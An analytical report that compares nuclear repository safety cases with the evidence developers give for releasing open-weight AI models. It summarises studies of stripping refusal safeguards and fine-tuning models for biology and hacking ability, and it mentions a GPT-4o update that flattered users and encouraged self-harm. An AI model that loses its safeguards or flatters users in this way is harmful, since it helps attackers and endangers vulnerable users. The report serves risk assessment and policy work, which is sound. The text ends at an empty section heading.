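### Two recent safety cases

Finland has taken a safety case for spent fuel further than any other country. Posiva submitted an earlier version to support its application to build the repository, and the regulator, STUK, accepted it (STUK, 2020). STUK sent the government its favourable statement on construction in February 2015. The earlier version included calculations of releases and dose, and a separate report on complementary considerations, such as natural analogues.

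Posiva then had to update the case to get its operating licence. The new version relied on the copper and iron canister, a bentonite buffer, clay backfill in the tunnels, seals and the bedrock as barriers. The design was still changing during the review. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* explains that Posiva had to describe even the smallest changes in detail so that the regulator could assess how they affected the argument for long-term safety.

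In a quarterly report quoted in World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, STUK blamed the delays in the licence review on deficient documents, modifications to the plant and the extent of the updates. It had also found uncertainties in the safety case, and their effects on long-term safety still needed analysis.

According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), STUK proposed conditions when it approved the facility in August 2026, including an earlier periodic safety assessment, an updated long-term safety case and additions to certain plans. STUK's project manager said Posiva should learn from its first experience of running the system. This is close to what NEA recommends, since the regulator found the safety case good enough to start disposal but still required Posiva to keep working on it.

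Switzerland is at an earlier stage. In November 2024, Nagra applied for a general licence, which settles the site and the main features of the project. According to Nagra's *Repository decision requires broad societal debate* (2024), the application shows that the site is the most suitable and that a repository there can meet the highest safety standards in the long term. The host rock is Opalinus Clay, a dense claystone about 175 million years old. Researchers have tested the same rock since 1996 in the Mont Terri underground laboratory, which is not a proposed disposal site. The Swiss argument relies heavily on the rock's properties and history, whereas the Finnish one gives the canister a larger role.

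The authorities can grant the licence if the repository protects people and the environment and the site's geology has proved suitable, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Licence procedure deep geological repositories*. Nagra's *The application has been submitted* gives 2027 as the expected end of the technical review by federal authorities and an international team from the OECD.

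### How the US approach differs

US rules start with a numerical test, and the regulator decides on the full record whether it has a reasonable expectation that the repository will pass. International guidance is concerned first with how the safety argument is structured, and each country sets its own numerical tests.

In practice the two overlap a good deal. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain also require more than a calculation. DOE must continue testing until closure, and the rules list laboratory tests, field investigations and natural analogues as ways to support the models. Under those rules an analogue mainly helps to justify part of the performance assessment, while in a safety case it can also serve as a direct argument that the site or the design is sound.

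In a safety case, the developer must explain in one place why it believes the repository will be safe and what it still doesn't know. An application of more than 8,000 pages could satisfy every US requirement and still leave the reader to piece that explanation together. But the developer writes the safety case and decides what to emphasise, while at a US licensing hearing, opponents can add evidence to the record that the applicant would not have chosen to present.

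## When do several arguments justify more confidence than one?

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) wrote in 2004 that complementary arguments can make up for each other's shortcomings. This works if the arguments have different shortcomings. If one mistake could make several arguments support a repository's safety, each extra argument adds less than it seems to, and sometimes it should make a regulator less confident.

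The arguments also have to support the same claim. NEA describes a safety case that relies on intact canisters at first, then on slow groundwater and stable waste, and finally on radioactive decay. These arguments partly cover different periods instead of reinforcing each other. Decay that makes the waste less hazardous by the year 500,000 does not protect someone who drinks from a well in the year 5,000.

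Confidence in a safety claim can be much higher when any one part of the argument is enough to support it than when all the parts are needed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence in three parts of a safety argument. If each part could support the whole claim alone, and the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2, so confidence is 99.7 per cent. If the claim needs all three parts to be right, confidence is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 61 per cent.

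### How much two successes are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

Suppose an applicant has two arguments that a site is safe, one from a model of groundwater flow and one from the age of the groundwater. Each supports safety 90 per cent of the time if the site is safe and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. One result in favour of safety therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After one such result, a regulator who started with even odds has odds of 9 to 1 that the site is safe, or 90 per cent confidence.

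The two arguments are independent if, once we know whether a site is safe, the result of one does not help predict the result of the other. The regulator can then multiply the ratios. Two successes give odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent confidence.

Now suppose that both arguments assume the boreholes give a fair picture of the rock. This assumption is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the site is safe, and both arguments then succeed regardless. Each argument's overall success rates are still 90 and 10 per cent, so its rates when the assumption holds must be slightly lower:

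safe site: (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

unsafe site: (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

The probability that both succeed is then:

safe site: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.895² ≈ 0.811

unsafe site: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Without rounding, the combined likelihood ratio is 15.4 instead of 81. Confidence is 15.4 / 16.4, or about 94 per cent, and the remaining doubt is five times as large as before. About 95 per cent of the unsafe sites that pass both tests do so because the shared assumption has failed. A regulator who examined each argument's track record separately would not detect this problem.

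Adding more arguments with the same weakness lowers confidence. A third success lowers the ratio to 14.6. Ten successes out of ten lower it to 7.2, which gives 88 per cent confidence, less than a single success gives. Even at a safe site, all ten arguments would succeed only 36 per cent of the time, so ten successes start to suggest that the assumption has failed.

### Multi-legged arguments

Engineers who assess safety-critical software call a case with several separate arguments "multi-legged". The case for the software that protects the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B power station had two legs, one about how well the developers had worked and the other about analysis and tests of the finished software.

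Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to calculate how much confidence a second argument, or leg, adds. In their model, each leg has evidence and assumptions. For example, if a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99 per cent sure that the tests are realistic, their doubt about the failure rate may double to about 2 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not remove the doubt about whether the tests are realistic.

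In another example, the evidence leaves 10 per cent doubt even if the assumptions are true, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are false. One leg gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent confidence. With a second leg like it, the remaining doubt is:

doubt = 0.1 × (1 − r) + r

Here r is the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 0.01 and confidence rises to 89.1 per cent. If r is 0.05, confidence rises only to 85.5 per cent, and if the assumptions always fail together, it stays at 81 per cent. The formula is conservative because it gives two sound legs no more weight than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2 per cent when the assumptions fail independently.

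The benefit therefore depends heavily on r, which is hard to estimate. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that anyone can simply assume independence. If engineers discover that their tests were unrealistic, they have probably misunderstood the system in some general way and should also trust their other assumptions less.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled two legs in more detail, a long series of tests without a failure and a mathematical verification that the program matched its specification. A verified program can still be dangerous if its specification is wrong, and testers can miss failures if they have a faulty "oracle", the means of judging whether each output is correct. An error in the specification also makes an error in the oracle more likely.

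Littlewood and Wright linked these possibilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. They assumed pessimistically that a program always passes verification when the specification is wrong, and that a faulty oracle never reveals a failure. They used twelve adjustable numbers to represent an expert's beliefs.

With one fairly plausible set of beliefs, each leg alone left 12 per cent doubt that the program would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Both legs together left 4.5 per cent. This is a real improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 per cent. With a different set of beliefs, adding verification to the tests reduced confidence:

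| Evidence | Confidence that the program meets the target |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example thought a program had less than a 1 per cent chance of passing verification against a correct specification. A pass therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. In a third example, testing alone raised confidence from 59 to 71 per cent, but adding testing to a successful verification raised it only from 67.018 to 67.025 per cent.

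Littlewood and Wright thought that some of the beliefs behind the drop in confidence might be unrealistic, and they did not say whether real experts would run into the problem. The size of the drop may well be unusual, but the reason for it is the same as in the example of the ten arguments, and would apply whenever a result is more likely with a mistake than without one.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a simpler method. If one argument gives 95 per cent confidence and another gives 90 per cent, the combined figure is 99.5 per cent if they are independent. They then multiply this by the assessor's confidence that the arguments are diverse. If that is 90 per cent, the result is 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the 95 per cent the better argument gives alone.

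This seems too harsh, because the assessor would still have the better argument if the two overlapped completely. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent. Even this figure assumes that a second argument can never do harm, and Littlewood and Wright showed that it can. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend a Bayesian network when the arguments depend on each other in complicated ways.

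### Which repository arguments are nearly independent?

Some arguments in a repository's safety case overlap much more than others. The judgments below are rough, because the overlap depends on how each programme collected and used its data.

| Pair of arguments | What they share | What the second adds |
|---|---|---|
| A low dose and a low flow of radioactivity, calculated with one model | The whole model of the waste and the rock | Almost nothing, if the doubt is about that model |
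| A model of groundwater flow and the age of the groundwater | Boreholes, and sometimes the same water samples | A good deal, unless analysts adjusted the model to fit the ages |
| Corrosion tests on copper and a limit based on the supply of sulphide | A judgment about which reactions matter | A check on the corrosion rate, but not on whether the list of reactions is complete |
| The Finnish and Swedish safety cases | Much the same canister design, and research on it | Little about the canister, more about how the design suits different rock |
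| A dose calculation and the natural reactors at Oklo | Some basic chemistry | Nearly independent evidence about uranium oxide and plutonium |

An applicant can also count the same evidence twice. If analysts use groundwater ages to choose the values in a flow model, the model's agreement with those ages is not a second argument. The same applies to a natural analogue they have already used to set a value in the dose calculation.

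A subtler problem is that different lines of argument may share staff and funders. In most programmes, the waste organisation pays for the drilling, the laboratory work and the models. The same managers may decide what to study, which surprising results to check again and when to stop, so any errors are likely to lean the same way, even if they are not the same error. Specialists who trained together may also leave out the same process without any pressure from a funder.

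An independent argument adds confidence in a claim only if it could come out differently if the claim were false. The evidence from Oklo, in Gabon, has little in common with a Finnish dose calculation, but it would be the same whether or not the Finnish site had an undiscovered fracture, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. A smooth salt profile in the clay at a proposed site is much better evidence about water flow there, because it comes from the rock in question.

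### Is agreement a sign of truth?

Philosophers have long debated whether agreement between different methods is a special kind of evidence. They often cite the French physicist Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century compared more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena such as the jiggling of tiny particles in liquid, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

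Robustness analysis applies the same reasoning to models. Analysts change a model's simplifying assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, they have good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumptions they changed, but it may still depend on assumptions that every version of the model shares.

Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants, such as the speed of light, even though many different people were making and checking the measurements.

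The formal debate concerns the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two kinds of variety. Evidence can be varied because its sources would go wrong for different reasons, or because it tests different consequences of the hypothesis.

Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail for the first kind. Suppose an instrument has a 30 per cent chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise gives positive readings at random 20 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, two positive readings from one such instrument give 92.1 per cent confidence, while one positive reading from each of two instruments gives 90.8 per cent. A random instrument would probably not give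 two positives in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau replied in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that an unreliable source may be biased instead of random. If it always gives the same answer, repeating the reading adds no information, and two independent instruments always do better than one. A wrong repository model is more like a biased source than a random one, because running it again with the same inputs reproduces the error. The exception that Bovens and Hartmann found is therefore a weak reason to rely on one model.

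Claveau and Grenier found exceptions for the second kind of variety, even with biased sources. In one example, a source with a 75 per cent chance of being reliable reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. Confidence in the hypothesis rises from 50 to 79 per cent after a positive report on one consequence, but falls to 67 per cent after a positive report on the other. Each consequence had only a one-in-three chance of occurring even if the hypothesis was true, so two positive reports made it more likely that the source was biased. If both positive reports had been about the same consequence, confidence would have stayed at 79 per cent.

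They concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". When two reports came from one source, testing different consequences was worse than repeating the same test for 28 per cent of the combinations of values that the model allows. That figure is a share of mathematical possibilities and may have little to do with how often the problem occurs in practice.

Later work has also given the thesis some support. In another set of Claveau's counter-examples, confidence falls as sources gradually become more independent. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that these counter-examples disappear under a simpler measure of independence. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) reports that a version of the thesis holds in many models, though not in general. So it seems sensible for a regulator to ask for varied evidence,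 as long as it also asks how the different sources could all be wrong.

### When the applicant chooses the arguments

A safety case is especially open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write it usually want to build the repository and have often worked on it for decades. NEA tells them to discuss unfavourable evidence, but also advises them to use their arguments to best effect and emphasise the most convincing ones.

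This has gone badly wrong in aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry later found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

Selection can weaken evidence even if every argument in the case is sound. Suppose an applicant tries ten independent arguments with the 90 and 10 per cent success rates used earlier, and presents only two that succeeded. At a safe site, it will almost certainly have two to present. At an unsafe site, the probability of at least two successes is:

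1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

The likelihood ratio is then about 1 / 0.26, or 3.8, so a regulator that starts from even odds should be 79 per cent confident that the site is safe. If the applicant had chosen the same two arguments in advance, that confidence would be 98.8 per cent. If the regulator learned that the other eight had failed, it should conclude that the site is almost certainly unsafe. The regulator therefore needs to know about every argument the applicant tried, including those it did not present.

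### Looking for the shared mistake

One remedy is to investigate the assumption the arguments share. In the borehole example, if new drilling showed that the assumption held, the likelihood ratio of the two successes would rise from 15.4 to 289, and confidence from 94 to 99.7 per cent. A third success that did not depend on the assumption would instead raise confidence to 99.3 per cent. Confirming the assumption therefore raises confidence slightly more here than adding a new argument, though it may be harder in practice.

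An alternative model helps if it differs from the original in the part being tested. NEA recommends comparing a computer code with other codes and with equations that have exact solutions. Comparing two codes that solve the same equations can reveal a programming error, but it can't reveal that both teams chose the wrong equations. To test the choice of equations, analysts need a model that makes different assumptions about how water moves or metal corrodes, and they need to say in advance what result would count against the original.

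Assessors can also deliberately look for counter-evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word "defeater" for a reason why an argument might fail. The assessor has to rebut each defeater, or accept it as a remaining doubt and show that the risk is negligible. The earlier *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats this kind of challenge as one of four ways to judge a case, alongside its logic, probabilities and remaining risks. The method gives critics a specific task, but it only covers defeaters that somebody has thought of. People from outside the programme, including its opponents, are more likely to think of one that its own staff have missed.

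Reviewers can learn more if they run their own calculations. EPA changed some of DOE's inputs for WIPP and calculated releases about four times higher, a result it probably would not have found by reading DOE's report. NRC staff went further for Yucca Mountain and developed their own performance assessment model.

Such a review is valuable because its conclusion can differ from the applicant's. In the borehole example, if a reviewer's independent argument failed after the applicant's two had succeeded, confidence would fall from 94 to 63 per cent. But the reviewer's model must not rely on the same doubtful data. A regulator that uses the applicant's corrosion rates in a new model can find a mistake in the applicant's model, but will probably repeat any mistake in the rates.

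## What evidence is offered today for releasing an AI model that cannot be recalled?

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, resembles closing a repository because the developer gives up monitoring, repair and recall. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, alter it and pass on copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model that people use through OpenAI's servers, made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the developer's own download page may slow the spread, but existing copies keep working.

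The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and block accounts, but a developer cannot see how someone uses a copy on their own computer.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can easily remove these refusals, and can switch off any separate filter that comes with the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. A test showing that the original model refuses dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence about the versions that malicious people will use.

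### Testing a deliberately altered model

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

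The altered copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model. On hacking, it scored below o3. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

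This is much better evidence than a test of refusals, because it concerns a model that an attacker could make. But both comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. In contrast, they may have overestimated what attackers could do with o3. They used a version without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by evading its safeguards, but OpenAI can monitor the real o3 and withdraw it.

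The study also assumes that nobody will improve the model much more than OpenAI did. The researchers did not expect dramatic gains from further training, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same kind. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but further training greatly improved a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its October successor as the same model with much more training. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, while one version of the successor solved 90.5 per cent. Few attackers have Moonshot's resources, but another laboratory or a government could have started from the same public weights. Tests of K3 as released could not have shown how much further training would improve it.

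Tests of altered models are also rare. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports one for Inkling, which the company released in 2026.

### Removing hazardous training material

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises later in training, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

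Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got up to three attempts to take control of each program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
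| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material reduced the model's gain over K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 to 47.7 percentage points. An attacker might make up that loss by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match what the version with the material did in three. In practice, the released model may fail some tasks however often it tries, so the true number is probably higher.

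The removal mattered more for the model's rank. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have beaten it without the removal. This supports Moonshot's claim that it was not pushing the limits of what open models can do. It does not show that the model is safe, since a model that can exploit four out of five of these flaws is a capable hacking tool. It also does not show how much further training an attacker would need to restore the missing skill.

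Removing dangerous knowledge may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, which a model has to learn from particular documents. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes research in which filtering the training data was over ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added later. The institute's researchers consider the two most important techniques for open models to be filtering and an audit by people with full access to the model, who can test what happens when they alter it.

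Even in biology the evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues also point out that a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers.

### Trials with people

A high score on a biology test does not necessarily mean that a model can help someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models give such help to novices, using 153 participants with little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly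 assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This offers limited reassurance, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, about twice the rate of the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

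When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed, but weak evidence that they did not help at all.

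The trial is also limited evidence about the open models of late 2026, because it tested closed models from mid-2025. The Decoder reports a British estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that holds for biology, open models as good as those in the trial had probably appeared by early 2026, around the time the researchers published their results. A developer could run a similar trial before releasing a model, but would have to delay the release for months.

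### Comparison with what people already have

Developers often argue that a release poses little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to what people can already do. The argument makes sense, because withholding a model protects few people if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument for Inkling. The model was comparable to existing open models in the company's own tests, in assessments by four outside organisations and in a study of altered versions.

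These results confirm each other less than they may seem to, because the four outside organisations mostly tested different things. Only FAR.AI examined whether Inkling could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines also used its own tests on the altered versions, so a flaw in those tests could affect both sets of results.

Governments can make the comparison more independent. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes examined K3 and published their results four days before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, and with the best closed models. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting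 the attacks.

K3 therefore added to what open models could do, although it was well behind closed ones. Its marginal risk looks smaller if the developer compares it with closed models than with open ones. The choice of test also matters, since K3 never took full control of the target in the institutes' 41 exploit tasks but did so in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. The two tests involve different software and may give the model different amounts of help, so neither score measures general hacking ability.

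Comparing each new model with the latest ones also allows risk to build up. Suppose each new model is 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available, and each developer calls the difference negligible. After ten releases, capability has risen by 63 per cent. Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of the decision to release gpt-oss, which they say relied on a "moving target".

The standard for comparison also shifts as closed models improve. According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, every advance in closed models would permit a more capable open one three months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of its hacking tests at the end of 2025,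 and that open models have since advanced quickly along the path set by closed ones. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing each model with what people could do at a fixed date, though the comparison would become less realistic over time.

### Releasing in stages and watching afterwards

A developer can also begin by offering access that it controls. Thinking Machines describes letting a small group use the model through the company's servers, then opening it to the public under monitoring, and possibly releasing the weights later. At each stage, the developer can look for unexpected uses, and defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

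Moonshot's recent releases included a short monitored stage. K3 was available for 11 days before its weights were due, and K3.1 Pro for 12. That was long enough for the British and American institutes to run some tests on K3, but too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. A longer monitored stage would help reveal accidents and unexpected behaviour. It would reveal less about deliberate misuse, because a careful attacker has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody is monitoring.

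Evidence of misuse after release is now accumulating. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. The centre did not say how much of the increase was due to open models.

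The report reveals a gap in developers' tests. The centre said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capabilities, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. A developer that tests only whether its model can do something new could miss this kind of harm. If a model cuts the cost of an attack by 90 per cent, an attacker with the same budget can attempt ten times as many.

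Reports like this can inform the next release and show defenders what to fix, but they come too late to change the decision to release a model whose weights are already public.

### What nobody knows how to do yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Some concern training data, such as whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack computers without harming its ability to defend them, or whether a model can learn dangerous skills from harmless material. Others concern defences against retraining. In tests by outsiders, the best of these defences have failed after a few hundred steps of further training. Even if a defence withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

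Testers also cannot try every alteration to a model, and they have no agreed way to choose which ones to try. They lack affordable methods for checking the thousands of altered models in circulation, or for tracing a model's origin after people have modified or merged it. Methods for sharing only part of a model during a trial period are slow, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the rest.

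Casper and colleagues examined ten model families. The documentation for six of them mentioned some safety-related selection of training data. The documentation for none of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Developers may have done some of these things without reporting them, but outsiders cannot count unreported work as evidence.

### Two proposals for release policy

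Thinking Machines proposes that a developer should choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, learn from it, and then decide whether to go further. The decision would depend on the model and on how prepared society was, so a model that was too risky one year might be acceptable the next. The company admits that this standard is incomplete. It has not yet said what evidence would justify the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, or how to measure society's readiness.

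Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open, but once a model exceeded a set risk threshold, only verified researchers could download it or work with it in a controlled environment. Government institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues suggest using safety cases to organise the evidence, and accept that some models may never be safe enough to open.

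Their proposal puts more of the burden on the developer to provide credible evidence that the risks are under control, and it gives outsiders a larger role. But it does not specify how much evidence is enough either, and one country's thresholds would offer little protection if a developer elsewhere published an equally capable model.

### What the law demands

California came close to setting a legal standard of proof in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier version required developers to have a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That August, after industry objections, legislators changed the requirement to "reasonable care".

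Reasonable assurance concerns whether there is good reason to believe that the model is safe enough, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct and has long been used by courts in negligence cases. A developer could take every precaution a careful company would and still have little idea what an altered copy of its model could do. The change mattered less than it might have because the final bill also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

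The bill especially worried open-weight developers because it would have covered copies altered by others, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on further training. That threshold is slightly above the budget OpenAI later assumed for its imagined attacker. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their use.

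A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers open weights. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a basic report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must meet before release.

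Under Senate Bill 53, a developer can disregard the risk from information that a model provides if people can find that information in much the same form elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. So, at least for dangerous information, a developer cannot use its competitors' releases as the baseline for marginal risk.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

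The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, including a safety margin, and release a model only if they judge that it meets their criteria. They must also consider whether their safeguards would survive retraining. Özcan and colleagues note that, because nobody can fully monitor an open model after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on documentation, warnings to users and safeguards applied before release.

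The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Trump administration has a voluntary review of advanced models, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. Some people argue that reviewing them would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to release either kind without safeguards. A review could also test altered copies, as OpenAI did, so it would still be useful if every safeguard failed.

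No developer appears to have published a full safety case for an open-weight release. The EU code comes closest to requiring one, because a developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The code requires only a summary for the public, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' account of Inkling contain some of the material such a report would include, but OpenAI's researchers said their paper was not meant as a final judgment on the release's risk.

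## Would the repository standard suit released AI models?

Nobody appears to have argued in print for applying "reasonable expectation" to AI models. The closest link is in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which cites in passing a 2004 Nuclear Energy Agency report on uncertainty in repository safety cases. AI researchers borrowed the safety case itself from older industries, including nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) mentions publishing a model's weights as one form of deployment, but deals mainly with internal use.

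Applying repository rules to released models is therefore a new idea that no regulator has tested. But researchers have published a good deal about the separate problems it raises.

### Proof, and the option of waiting

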